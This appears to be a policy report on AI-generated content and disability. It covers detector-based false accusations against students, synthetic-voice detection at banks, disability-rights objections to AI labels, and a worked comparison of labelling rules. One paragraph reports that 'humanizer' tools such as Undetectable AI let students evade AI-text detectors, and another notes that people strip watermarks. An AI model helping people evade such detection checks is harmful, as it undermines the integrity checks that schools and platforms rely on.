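Pangram also flagged 15% of recent original abstracts, but this result is harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors used AI. It flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues connect high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, which are common in the humanities. But Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013–15 in any field, including theology, so academic vocabulary alone is a poor explanation. It seems likelier that recent authors in theology and political science used AI more.

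Dishonest students can evade detectors with a "humanizer", a tool that rewords text to avoid detection, which honest students have no reason to seek out. Karr and colleagues ran the rewritten abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, and about 4% or fewer remained flagged. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram withstood a different humanizer, StealthGPT. Both results can hold because a detector may recognise one tool's patterns and miss another's, and the makers of detectors and humanizers keep updating their software. A student who openly polishes an essay with AI may thus face a greater risk of punishment than one who generates an essay and disguises it.

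### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who has been diagnosed with Level 2 autism, started at Adelphi University in New York State in August 2024. He belonged to the Bridges Program, the university's support program for autistic students. The court decision *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) describes what happened next.

In November, Newby submitted an essay for a course on world civilisation after getting help from a Bridges tutor. Turnitin returned an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for using generative AI, specifically Grammarly. According to the report, Newby said he had used Grammarly but that AI had not fabricated the essay. Grammarly can both correct grammar and generate text, so his answer did not settle whether he had done anything wrong. Newby denied using AI to write the essay and sent results from two other detectors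 his parents had run, Grammarly's own and ZeroGPT. Both put the chance that AI wrote it at 0%.

The university found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor emailed him, surprised that the integrity office had not made its own decision. The professor advised him to write back that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed to the academic integrity officer who had issued the finding, and the officer rejected the appeal two days later.

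Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions by bodies such as universities. A court will not rehear the evidence in such a case. It asks whether the decision had a rational basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules. On 28 January 2026 the judge, Randy Sue Marber, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, for four reasons:

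- The professor's email at least undermined the accusation on which the whole case rested.
- Adelphi had not given Newby the adviser of his choice that its code of conduct promised.
- The officer had failed to consider the results from the other two detectors.
- The same officer had decided both the case and the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

Newby won because of how the university handled the accusation, and a student without a disability could have won on the same grounds. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin is accurate or whether it treats autistic writers unfairly.

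The point about the other detectors is stronger legally than scientifically. A 0% result is good evidence only if the detector rarely misses AI text, and the decision includes no miss rates for these two. Even good detectors disagree fairly often. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those only Pangram found AI. Either side in a dispute can therefore try several detectors and cite whichever result helps its case. Adelphi should have considered Newby's results, but neither they nor the 100% score could prove whether he had used AI.

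Better evidence includes drafts, revision history and the student's own explanation of the work, all of which Karr and colleagues recommend. A student at the University of California, Davis cleared his name in 2023 with the edit history of a Google document, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). Edit history is less help to students who dictate, or who compose on a speech device and paste in the result, because theirs may look just like that of someone pasting from a chatbot.

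Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on the case, according to EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University*. Few students could spend that much to overturn an order to attend a workshop, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of false accusations. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI on an assignment, and Black teenagers were twice as likely to report this as white or Latino teenagers. Some of them may have used AI, but an error rate near 1% per essay could produce a similar figure over a year's work.

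### An accusation without a detector

An undergraduate with generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder sued the University of Michigan as Jane Doe. GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation* reports her claim that her disabilities give her writing a formal tone, meticulous structure and consistent style, and that her instructor in an introductory Great Books course misread these as signs of AI. The case involves no named detector.

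The instructor filed three accusations against her. According to the complaint, they rested on subjective judgements of her style and on a comparison with text the instructor had generated by giving an AI system her outline and feedback on her work. The instructor then treated the similarity between that text and her papers as proof.

If that account is accurate, the method was badly flawed. Two essays written from the same detailed outline will make the same points in the same order, whoever writes them. A fairer test would also compare the AI output from her outline with a paper known to have been written from it without AI. If that paper resembled the AI output as closely as hers did, the resemblance would not be evidence that she used AI.

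In December 2025 the university found that she had committed misconduct. It put her on probation and required a 1,000-word reflective essay, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). She sued on 9 February 2026, claiming violations of the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Rehabilitation Act and her right to due process. On 28 July Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let her continue under a pseudonym, ruling that her conditions did not involve the "utmost intimacy" that can justify anonymity. She must therefore disclose her diagnoses under her own name to argue that they led to the accusation. GradPilot, a company that sells essay-review software, reports that the court denied her a preliminary injunction in May and that the university's motion to dismiss was pending. No court has yet ruled on her central claim.

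The case suggests that switching off detectors will not end false accusations. Anyone can measure a detector's errors by running it on 1,000 essays by students with obsessive-compulsive disorder and counting the flags, but an instructor's false-positive rate is unknown. Jabarian and Imas cite research in which experts successfully recognised AI text, but the machine-learning experts in Akpinar and colleagues' study could not reliably tell which research abstracts involved AI. A formal, orderly style is weak evidence of AI use because universities teach students to write that way.

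In the six American lawsuits that GradPilot lists, no court has so far ruled that using a detector is unlawful. In one, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota lost his appeal against an expulsion based on a GPTZero result and faculty members' judgement. Regulators have instead targeted false advertising. GradPilot reports that the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised a detector as 98% accurate when it was right about 53% of the time.

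### Detecting synthetic voices

Audio detectors use the same basic method. A classifier learns to distinguish recordings of human speech from synthesised speech, and someone sets a threshold for its score. A more accurate text detector would have helped Newby, if his account is true, but a more accurate audio detector is worse for an honest user like Nick Varley, because his voice is synthetic and a perfect detector would flag it every time.

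Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls in a day, including ten from fraudsters with cloned voices and ten from customers who speak through voice aids. A perfect detector of synthetic speech flags 20 calls, half of them from honest callers. If the bank hangs up on every flagged caller, it cuts off all its customers with voice aids. The FCC has asked whether blocking tools would stop calls from people with speech disabilities, and this example shows why the question matters even if the tools never make a mistake.

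Some banks also use the voice as a password, comparing the caller with an earlier recording. If a customer has motor neurone disease, their natural speech may no longer match the recording. If they switch to a clone of their old voice, it may match well but set off a separate check for synthetic speech. The bank has good reason to flag the clone, since a thief with a copy of it would sound the same. Jennifer Wexton's staff limited access to her voice for a similar reason. A bank that wants to serve such customers needs another way to identify them, such as a passcode or a registered device.

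Detectors may also misclassify slurred speech as synthetic when the speaker uses no synthesiser. A classifier trained mainly on healthy speakers could treat unusual timing or a flat pitch as a sign of a machine. An error rate measured on healthy speakers would not reveal this, just as testing on eighth-graders' essays did not reveal how the 2023 detectors would treat people learning English. Before a bank or phone company relies on such a tool, it should measure the error rate separately for people with impaired speech.

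## The disability-rights case against origin-based rules

A more accurate voice detector does not help a bank customer who speaks through a synthesiser, because the problem is the rule the detector enforces. Such a rule is origin-based, meaning it applies because AI made the content, whether or not the content misleads anyone. Disability scholars, advocates and lawyers offer several separate arguments against such rules. Few of them have written directly about AI voice labels, so parts of the case rest on work about related subjects.

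### Having to disclose a disability

Someone who speaks with a natural-sounding cloned voice can call a car dealer without revealing anything about their health. If the law makes them announce that the voice is artificial, the dealer may wonder whether they have a medical condition.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how this can violate privacy even when the information is true and several people already know it. In her account, each setting has norms about what information is shared, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Passing information on violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. For example, a man who tells his doctor and his family that he is losing his speech has not agreed to tell a car dealer.

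Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, used the theory to interpret interviews with 12 disabled Americans about what they tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants tended to disclose "by need rather than by name". One blind participant told the assistant to leave out asterisks. A wheelchair user, whose employer of five and a half years had never learned their diagnosis, asked the assistant for accessible outings without naming the condition.

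The distinction between a need and a diagnosis applies to voices too, although the interviews were about typing to chatbots and only one participant reported a speech disability. A caller who types slowly may want to open with "I use a speech device, so please give me time to answer", because that helps the conversation. A legally required notice that the voice is artificial gives the listener a reason to be suspicious and nothing else to act on. It also removes the caller's choice about whom to tell. One blind participant in Taheri and colleagues' study used to message rideshare drivers asking them to call out on arrival, and some cancelled when they learned the passenger was blind.

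A notice may also reach people the speaker never had in mind. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, mostly because they thought of it as a helper that would not judge them. Three told it less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they thought of the company that stores the conversation. A spoken notice similarly reaches both the person on the call and whoever later obtains the recording. The permanent metadata that India requires would reveal even more, because anyone with a few years of a person's voice messages could see when the marks began, and so roughly when the person stopped using their own voice. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) raises the same worry about other data, noting that a system able to detect disability can also track how it progresses.

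Disclosure can reveal someone else's disability. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (2026), a team of disabled and non-disabled researchers worried about revealing a teammate's disability to an AI system while making material accessible. A label on a podcast with two presenters could reveal that one of them uses a voice clone because of a disability, even if the other presenter uploads the file and ticks the disclosure box.

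How much a synthetic-voice notice reveals about the speaker depends on who else uses synthetic voices. If hardly anyone else does, listeners will guess that the speaker is ill. If salespeople and fraudsters use them routinely, listeners will first suspect a sales call or fraud, and the speaker can remove that suspicion only by explaining the illness. The privacy argument is weak when the audience already knows about the illness, as Nick Varley's fellow councillors do. It is strongest for calls to strangers, who also have the most reason to fear fraud.

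### A warning on the only voice a person has

A podcaster who dislikes an "AI-generated" notice can switch off the software and speak, but a person with advanced motor neurone disease cannot. Weinberg and colleagues write that a speech device's voice becomes the user's "public voice", the one that colleagues, friends and strangers associate with them. A warning about the voice is therefore hard to separate from a warning about the person.

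The disability activist Alice Wong lost her speech in 2022 after a punctured lung and pneumonia. In *How ableism impacts people who need and use AAC* (augmentative and alternative communication), Wong (2025) describes coming home as a nonspeaking person "in a world that privileges speaking and hearing". She wanted AAC users to take part in public "unapologetically" and to change how conversation works, partly by teaching speaking people to slow down. Wong was not writing about AI labels, but a compulsory notice conflicts with what she asked for, because it treats speech from a larynx as normal and requires everyone else to explain the difference before they begin.

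Light, Fager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dismantling societal barriers that limit people who need or use AAC* that communication partners largely control AAC users' chances to participate. A listener can hang up, lose patience during a pause or turn to the carer. *It's Complicated* (2026), a review of AI in AAC devices, adds that voices with the wrong tone or accent can leave users misunderstood and may affect how others perceive them. A notice would give listeners one more reason to discount what they hear.

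No experiment has measured that effect, and some AAC users talk freely about their voices being artificial. The argument is therefore stronger against the wording of disclosures and the requirement to make them than against disclosure itself. It is strongest when the same few words introduce both scam calls and a disabled person's ordinary remarks, because listeners will learn what the words mean mostly from whichever they hear more often.

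### The right to choose how to communicate

Article 21 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to ensure that disabled people can express themselves "through all forms of communication of their choice". The Convention counts augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) among these forms, and Article 22 protects the privacy of disabled people's health information on an equal basis with others. The EU is a party to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, and relies on the Americans with Disabilities Act. Regulations under that Act require state and local governments, including courts, to make communication with disabled people as effective as communication with everyone else. These governments must give primary consideration to the aid the person asks for, and must provide aids in a way that protects the person's privacy and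 independence.

None of these provisions forbids a label. A notice does not stop anyone from speaking, and a government could defend it as a small burden that helps prevent fraud. The Convention's standard of equality still helps in judging particular rules. Suppose a council gives each member three minutes to speak and requires synthetic speech to carry a five-second notice at the start and after each of the first two minutes. A member who uses a speech device loses 15 seconds, a twelfth of the time every other member gets. Blocking a call because a detector recognised synthetic speech is a much clearer violation of equal access, because the person cannot communicate at all.

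*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* points out that people with communication disabilities may be unable to convey highly sensitive information without technology. A patient who can speak and doesn't want a marked recording of a conversation about cancer can just talk to the doctor, but an AAC user whose voice service marks its audio has to accept the mark or find another voice.

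### What an exemption costs

Legislators usually answer these arguments with an exemption for assistive technology, but someone then has to decide who qualifies. Medical proof is a poor test, though the obvious one, because it makes people document a disability to avoid a notice that their voice is AI-generated.

Requiring a diagnosis would also fail some people who clearly need the technology. Lori Cohen, an American trial lawyer, woke one morning in March 2022 unable to speak. Nearly two years later, doctors had found neither an explanation nor a cure, according to *Not Going Away* (2024), an article reprinted by her firm, Greenberg Traurig. She could not have completed a form that asked for a diagnosis. American rules on service dogs offer a less intrusive model. Staff may ask whether a person needs the dog because of a disability and what task it performs, but they may not demand documents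 or ask what the disability is.

Many people with a genuine need are near the edge of the category or outside it:

- **Aphasia.** A stroke can damage a person's ability to find words, so they may need software that proposes wording as well as sound. The EU's marking exemption covers assistive technology that only transforms what the person put in, and may not stretch that far.
- **Dyslexia.** A dyslexic tenant may need a model to turn a dictated complaint into a readable letter. Most exemptions for voice aids would not help with that.
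- **A temporary condition.** Someone recovering from throat surgery may need a synthetic voice for three weeks and never think of themselves as disabled.
- **A condition that varies.** Someone may manage a short chat but not a speech, and listeners who heard the chat may suspect them of pretending.

Taheri and colleagues' distinction suggests a better question for all four, which is what the person needs the software to do.

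A company that does not want to ask customers about their health could try to infer the answer from their behaviour. This is technically plausible, since researchers have found signs of disability in ordinary data such as mouse movements, but the company would then be collecting the information that the exemption was supposed to keep private. Disabled people have reason to be wary. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind on having sensitive documents read aloud. Sixty per cent of respondents would choose an AI reader over a human as long as the tool did not store the images or pass them on. Among disabled respondents, just 17% would choose it if a technology company received the images. One interviewee, turned down quickly for an internship at a company that makes an AI assistant, wondered whether the company had looked at their chat history. There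 is no evidence that it had, but requiring people to tell a voice company about an illness to get an exemption would invite the same suspicion.

A group of American consumer and privacy organisations preferred the FCC's alternative to the exemption, which was to exclude assistive devices from the definition of "artificial voice" (Saunders, Frascella and colleagues, 2024, *Comments of National Consumer Law Center*). They compared such a device to a prosthetic implant, since both use technology to voice what the person wants to say. They also thought that the Act's condition about the cost of mobile calls left the FCC no power to exempt such calls.

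These groups supported a notice at the start of calls in which a person is expected to converse with an AI, such as debt collection, where many people do not realise that no human is on the line. They wanted no notice in a simple pharmacy reminder in a generic voice, or in a simple informational message in a real person's voice if that person made or permitted it and the recipient had agreed to hear from them. Their scheme sorts calls mainly by the risk of confusion, although it still requires consent for all of them.

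The definition covers only devices that disabled people use, so someone may still have to decide who counts as disabled. An exemption with a registration form would require every user to answer that question in advance, whereas under the definition it would arise only if someone complained about a particular call. Most calls to friends, shops and surgeries would never lead to a complaint. A fraudster could falsely claim to be covered, but fraudsters are already breaking the law and are unlikely to worry about one more false claim.

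### Labels that blind people do not find

Labels are also supposed to inform disabled people. Ide and colleagues interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 blind or low-vision people in the United States for about an hour each. The participants shared their screens while they went through AI-generated images, videos and audio that the researchers had chosen from YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Each item carried at least one sign of its AI origin, and the researchers counted how many people used each kind of sign before anyone pointed it out.

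| Sign of AI origin | Blind or low-vision (of 13) | Sighted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | 4 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Creator's description | 3 | 8 |
| Comments | 1 | 6 |
| Visible mark or logo on the picture | 0 | 8 |
| Platform's one-line label | 0 | 5 |
| Platform's note inside the expanded description | 1 | 1 |
| Label that rotates with other information | 0 | 1 |

The platforms' own labels worked poorly for both groups, but blind and low-vision participants almost never encountered them. Screen readers cannot read text embedded in video. Several labels had no heading to jump to, so users had to go through the page item by item to find them. Audio from autoplaying videos played over the screen reader. Instagram's automatic image descriptions described the picture but not its origin. A participant who works in digital accessibility also criticised YouTube's phrase "Altered or synthetic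 content" as legalese that would not help people with cognitive disabilities.

The counts come from a small group who mostly used laptops, so they are not reliable estimates of rates among blind people in general. The rotating label appeared only in Instagram's mobile app, which partly explains its poor result. Still, the gap on visible marks, eight against none, is to be expected because those marks exist only as pixels. Ide and colleagues also cite earlier research in which platforms' misinformation warnings were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users.

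The AI Act requires its notices to meet the applicable accessibility requirements, so a purely visual icon is not enough in the EU. Blind participants strongly preferred an audio notice, ideally before the video starts so that it doesn't compete with the screen reader, but an audible notice before every clip would burden someone who speaks through a device. Text that a screen reader can find, under a proper heading near the top of the page, would serve blind users without interrupting the speaker. A live radio interview has no page for such text, so the conflict remains there. Deaf audiences need any spoken disclaimer to appear in the captions as well.

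### Disagreement among disabled people

Not all disabled people want fewer rules about AI. The dispute over whether AAC software puts words into users' mouths is partly among people who care about those users' independence. Beth Moulam, who uses AAC, frames it as a choice between measuring authorship and measuring agency. Her article appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of reports and commentary curated by the newsletter Disability Debrief. The newsletter itself avoids most AI and has published its reasons and exceptions. In April 2026 it warned that "reckless use of AI tools" could undermine advocacy that depends on disabled people sharing their own experience.

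The list also includes a 2025 report on accounts that used AI to put facial features typical of Down syndrome on sexualised images of women to promote paid subscriptions. These accounts fail the working test of legitimacy on attribution and probably on reliance, since some subscribers presumably believed that the women existed. A label would help only some of the people affected, because the images demean and harm people with Down syndrome even when nobody is fooled.

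Honest disabled storytellers use much the same AI tools as people who make deceptive content. For *Creating Disability Story Videos with Generative AI*, Niu, Clements and Kim (2026) worked with nine members of a disability advocacy group who made one-minute videos about their own lives. ChatGPT drafted a six-scene script, DALL-E made the pictures and ElevenLabs supplied the voice. The participants could show moments that nobody had filmed and tell a story about discrimination without showing their faces to people who might harass them. The pictures sometimes showed a disability or a piece of equipment incorrectly. Niu and colleagues warn that platforms' restrictions on AI content could unintentionally hinder such storytelling.

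An "AI-generated" label would look the same on an invented woman with Down syndrome and on a true story by someone who wants to stay anonymous. Requiring every storyteller to prove their identity in public would expose people who need anonymity to catch the fabricated stories. A better check is to have someone trustworthy vouch for the story. If an advocacy group publishes the video and confirms that a member lived through the events, viewers have an accountable source without learning the member's name.

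### One community's rule for assistive use

Stimpunks, an organisation of neurodivergent and disabled people, has written a policy for its own website that tries to separate assistive uses of AI from others. Its central principle for personal testimony is "facilitate, not shape identity". Stimpunks welcomes AI-assisted testimony when the person directs it, including from people who do not speak and for whom generative AI is part of their voice, but not testimony in which the AI supplies the meaning.

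Stimpunks has stricter rules for art. It does not publish AI-generated art, but contributors may use AI tools if they have a specific creative vision, the tool removes a barrier they could not otherwise work around, they keep full creative control, and they disclose the use accurately. For example, an artist may use AI to clean up the background of a drawing or generate a rough composition to work from, but not to produce a finished illustration. The credit must state what the AI did, following the model "Art by [name] with AI-assisted [function]."

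This form of disclosure is more informative than "AI-generated" and avoids much of the privacy problem, since readers learn what the software did without learning why the artist needed it. Stimpunks recognises that people could use the access argument to excuse wholesale generation, and proposes asking "whether the AI is removing a barrier or replacing a human". When the answer is unclear, Stimpunks will err on the side of caution.

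The test works best in a small organisation whose staff can ask contributors how they made something. A platform that receives millions of uploads cannot do this, and rejecting every unclear case would exclude many of the people with unusual needs. The art rule also seems hard on someone whose tremor prevents them from finishing a picture, when a writer with comparable difficulties may use AI to help with prose. Stimpunks defends the difference partly by arguing that image generators exploit disabled artists, who are often poorly paid. That is a reason to restrict AI art, but it is unrelated to whether the art deceives.

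### An avatar in a New York court

On 26 March 2025 Jerome Dewald, a 74-year-old without a lawyer, appeared before a New York appeals court in an employment dispute. The court had given him permission to play a recorded video. The man on the screen was decades younger than Dewald, and a few seconds into the argument Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether he was counsel for the case. "I generated that," Dewald replied. "That's not a real person." The justice said she did not appreciate being misled and had the video switched off, according to *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (Neumeister, 2025).

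Accounts of Dewald's reasons differ in emphasis. Neumeister reports that he wanted to avoid his usual mumbling and stumbling, and Deccan Herald's *Man employs AI avatar in legal appeal, and judge isn't amused*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes difficulty in earlier proceedings. Neither mentions an illness. But Dewald told The Register, a technology news site, that he had trouble speaking at length after throat cancer about 25 years earlier. Gizmodo's *Pro Tip* presents this as the reason he asked to use a video. The judge's remarks suggest that the court had heard a similar explanation. According to Tangermann's *Judge Goes Ballistic When Man Shows AI-Generated Video in Court*, she objected that he had talked to court staff for more than 30 minutes, and said that "either you are suffering from an ailment" that prevents speech "or you don't".

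The disability critique applies well to that remark. A person may be able to talk to a clerk for half an hour but not to present a legal argument to five judges. Once the video was off, Dewald argued in person, stammering and pausing to read from his phone. The court was streaming the hearing on YouTube, so a question about his health reached far more people than the staff who had handled his application. The judge did have a reason for suspicion, because Dewald ran a company that offered AI tools to people representing themselves. She told him not to use the courtroom to launch his business.

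The critique does not excuse the avatar. Dewald had meant to use a digital copy of himself but could not get it to work in time, so he chose a stock figure called Jim. The judges therefore saw a stranger arguing the case and reasonably wondered whether he was a lawyer. This matters in court because a litigant may represent himself but may not have an unlicensed friend argue for him. An unannounced human actor would have misled the judges in the same way. In his letter of apology, Dewald acknowledged that he had "inadvertently misled" the court but said he never intended to deceive it.

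Lori Cohen had already met the same need without a dispute. In autumn 2023 she argued motions before Judge Richard Licht in Rhode Island using a clone of her voice, built from recordings of her past speeches and court appearances. She asked permission first, as she always does, and told opposing counsel. Licht agreed once he knew the court stenographer was comfortable with it. He interrupted her with questions, as he would anyone, and she typed the answers. Cohen had advantages that Dewald lacked, including a large law firm, a consultant to prepare the audio and a judge who had known her for years.

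Courts could give people like Dewald the same opportunity with one question on the application form, asking whether the recording will use a synthetic voice or show anyone other than the applicant. The judges would have had the information they needed before the hearing. Only the court and the other side would have seen his answer, and he would not have had to mention cancer.

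## Whether rules should turn on origin, deception or accountability

Requiring people to disclose on a court form whether a recording uses a synthetic voice is an origin-based rule. It suits a courtroom, where a clerk reads every form and a judge can ask questions, but most synthetic media reach people without such review. A rule for those settings can mark everything that AI made, act only against content that deceives, or depend on who is accountable for the content.

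### The case for marking by origin

A company that runs a voice generator knows that its audio is synthetic, but not whether a customer will use a file to read a bedtime story, address a council or impersonate a bank. A duty to mark every file therefore relies only on what the company already knows. WITNESS (2026), commenting on a draft of the EU's code, describes the goal as "not to police intent" but to give people consistent signals about how content was made, so they can judge it themselves.

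An origin mark also stays accurate when content changes hands. WITNESS notes that AI video often loses its original context and can shift from satire or entertainment to deception. Suppose a comedian posts an AI-generated fake speech to followers who know it is a joke. A finding that the clip isn't misleading would be right that day but wrong a week later, when a stranger reposts it as news. A mark identifying it as AI-generated would still be accurate.

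The volume of fakes also matters. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned in 2024 that fraudsters were using AI to impersonate people "with eerie precision and at a much wider scale", according to the FTC. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC (2026)). Many of those scams need no AI, but CyberScoop's *The FTC’s AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026), citing the FBI, puts losses to scams using cloned voices of distressed relatives at nearly $900 million. An investigator may need days to establish that one caller lied, while a generator can watermark every file automatically.

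Exemptions from an origin-based rule bring back the judgements that the rule avoids. WITNESS opposes exempting even creative work from disclosure, because enforcement would then depend on subjective ideas of satire and art. Its position is easier to accept because it wants a neutral icon, closer to an information symbol than a warning, which would be a small burden on satirists.

Origin records can protect honest people too. Alimardani and colleagues argue that if the tool used to sharpen the Tehran protest image had recorded the changes and the original source, people could still have verified the authentic footage underneath. They accept that metadata can be stripped or faked, but think an imperfect open standard is a better basis for enforcement than detectors alone.

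### Where origin fails

Marks can be removed, and the people the rule targets have the most reason to remove them. WITNESS cites Sora, OpenAI's video generator, whose visible watermarks people stripped with dedicated tools within days of its release. Marking is even harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. WITNESS argues that their developers can comply fully only by building the mark in during training, because after release anyone can generate content outside the law's reach. Nick Varley has no reason to remove a mark from his speech, but a thief with a copy of his voice does, so the marks that survive will be disproportionately on honest content.

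Origin is also less definite than it seems. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a legal analysis of the AI Act, discusses Google's "best take" feature, which combines the best faces from several shots into a group photograph of a moment that never happened. It warns that unclear provisions could make the Act's exceptions too broad or too limited. The Commission's later examples exempt red-eye removal and cover face replacement, but they don't clearly settle this case, because "best take" replaces a face with the same person's face from a few seconds earlier.

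The larger problem is that much deception involves no AI. How much this matters depends on how common each kind of content is, as a worked example can show.

### One thousand clips

In an example with invented numbers, a platform hosts 1,000 clips. AI made 300 of them, and 30 of those deceive their audience. The other 700 are ordinary recordings, and 40 of those deceive, mostly through false captions or misleading cuts. In total, 70 clips are deceptive and 930 are honest.

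| Rule | Deceptive clips caught | Honest clips marked | Share of marked clips that deceive | Clips someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every synthetic clip | 30 | 270 | 10% | None |
| Label synthetic clips, with an exemption for benign uses | 27 | 70 | 28% | Up to 203 |
| Have a reviewer look for deception in every clip | 56 | 28 | 67% | 1,000 |
| Have the reviewer check only the synthetic clips | 24 | 8 | 75% | 300 |

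The exemption frees 200 honest clips from the label, but three fakes also claim it. The reviewer catches 80% of deceptive clips and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones. In the last row, software checks clips for machine-readable marks and sends only the marked ones to the reviewer. Viewers see a notice only if the reviewer finds deception.

Reviewing every clip catches the largest number of deceptive clips and marks far fewer honest ones than either labelling rule, but at two minutes a clip, 1,000 clips take about 33 hours. A platform that receives 10 million clips a day would need more than 40,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the synthetic clips cuts the work by 70% and marks the fewest honest clips, but it misses all 40 deceptive clips that aren't synthetic. User reports could bring some of these to a reviewer.

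Other assumptions can change the ranking:

- **How much deception is synthetic.** If 60 of the 70 deceptive clips were synthetic, labelling every synthetic clip would catch 60 and the reviewer only 56. Labelling wins on this measure whenever the synthetic share of deception exceeds the reviewer's catch rate.
- **Whether fakes carry marks.** The table assumes that they all do. If half the deceivers use tools that add no mark, or strip it, labelling every marked clip catches 15, and still marks 270 honest clips. Checking only marked clips catches 12.
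- **How good the reviewer is.** If the reviewer wrongly flags 7.5% of honest clips, they mark as many as the rule with an exemption, and at 29% as many as labelling everything. An 80% catch rate may be generous, because spotting an old flood in a new caption takes facts that are not in the clip.
- **How rare deception is.** If only seven clips in 1,000 deceived anyone, the reviewer would catch about six and wrongly flag about 30. Five out of six flags would be wrong, for the same reason that essay detectors accuse more innocent students where cheating is rare.
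- **What a mark costs.** A wrong "misleading" flag does more harm than an accurate "AI-generated" label. If it does ten times as much, the reviewer's 28 wrong flags outweigh the 270 labels.

The rows also differ in what counts as catching a fake. A reviewer's flag identifies the clip as deceptive, whereas an "AI-generated" label leaves viewers to judge that for themselves, and in the experiments such labels lowered belief only modestly.

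The exemption spares 200 honest clips from a notice but misses three fakes, which is about 67 clips spared for each fake missed. For jokes and holiday videos, that seems a good trade-off. For calls that ask people to move money, the exemption can be reckless, because one missed fake could easily do more harm than 67 needless notices. If 20 fakes claimed the exemption, it would spare only ten honest clips for each fake missed.

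### Four designs and the three cases

The proposals below keep some information about origin but change what a label or penalty depends on.

| Design | Varley's cloned voice | Dubbed speech | Tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "recipe" of human and AI contributions | Can show that he wrote the words, and also that he did not speak them aloud | Can link to the original and show whether a translator checked the dub | Hard to attach to an email |
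| Labels only for content likely to mislead | None in the council chamber; uncertain on the radio | Probably, if it copies the speaker's voice | None |
| Verification of the accountable speaker | He or the council vouches for the recording | The speaker vouches for words they may not understand | The signature already does this |
| Penalties for impersonation | None for him; possible for a thief who uses his voice | None if the speaker agreed | None, unless it poses as someone else's letter |

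#### The recipe

WITNESS has urged governments to move beyond "AI or not-AI" binaries. Its alternative, the recipe, would give viewers one interactive icon that they could open to see what people and AI each contributed. WITNESS objected to an icon with several grades, such as AI-assisted and AI-generated, because people might not understand the grades. It still disputed the icon in its comments on the second draft (WITNESS (2026)), and the final code kept an icon built around the letters "AI".

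A recipe is most useful when someone uses genuine material to make something false. WITNESS (2025) gives the example of archival photographs animated to show events that never happened. Viewers couldn't learn from either an "AI-generated" or an "authentic" label that the photographs are real but the motion is invented. Starling Lab (2026) proposes a kind of nutrition label for three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. For example, the label would show that a scene came from 47 photographs and that about 60% of what viewers see derives from them. A reconstruction from 500 authenticated photographs deserves more confidence than one from a single image and a prompt, though AI may have helped with both.

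*Unspectacular Feed* describes a system of this kind, which was tested with 15 creators and 15 viewers using posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators could attach their source images, give the purpose of each AI step and draw around the altered part of a picture. Viewers could blur the altered parts. Creators said these tools helped them explain their choices precisely, and viewers became more aware of partial edits. Viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the picture more. That seems reasonable, since an invented picture can be carefully documented. Earlier interviews for the project also revealed a drawback, because one artist regarded prompts as proprietary creative work and did not want to publish them.

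A recipe discloses origin, so it does not identify deception by itself. It could still help readers spot an old photograph presented as recent, a deception that involves no AI. If a camera signs the date of a flood photograph and the record survives, a reader can see that the picture is five years old.

For Varley, a detailed recipe could be worse than a crude label. "Text typed by the speaker, sound generated in a clone of his voice" makes clear that AI didn't write the speech, but it also gives listeners more reason to suspect he has a health problem. WITNESS asks that records contain no personally identifiable information by default. That would keep his name out of the file, but listeners could still draw the same inference about his health. A better entry would say that the speaker wrote the words and omit how he entered them.

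#### Labels for content likely to mislead

The EU already has a rule close to this design. Its Digital Services Act places the strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 35(1)(k), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers any "generated or manipulated image, audio or video" that closely resembles real people, things or events and falsely appears authentic or truthful. Platforms are to mark such content prominently and give users an easy way to flag it. *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, compares this with the AI Act, which puts the duty on whoever uses the AI system.

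The wording does not mention AI, so it covers a scene faked by hand in ordinary editing software. It would not cover an unaltered flood photograph with a false caption, because nobody generated or manipulated the image. In the imagined thousand clips, it would reach some of the 40 ordinary deceptions and miss others. Its force is also limited, because Article 35 lists marking as one of several measures that platforms may take against systemic risks.

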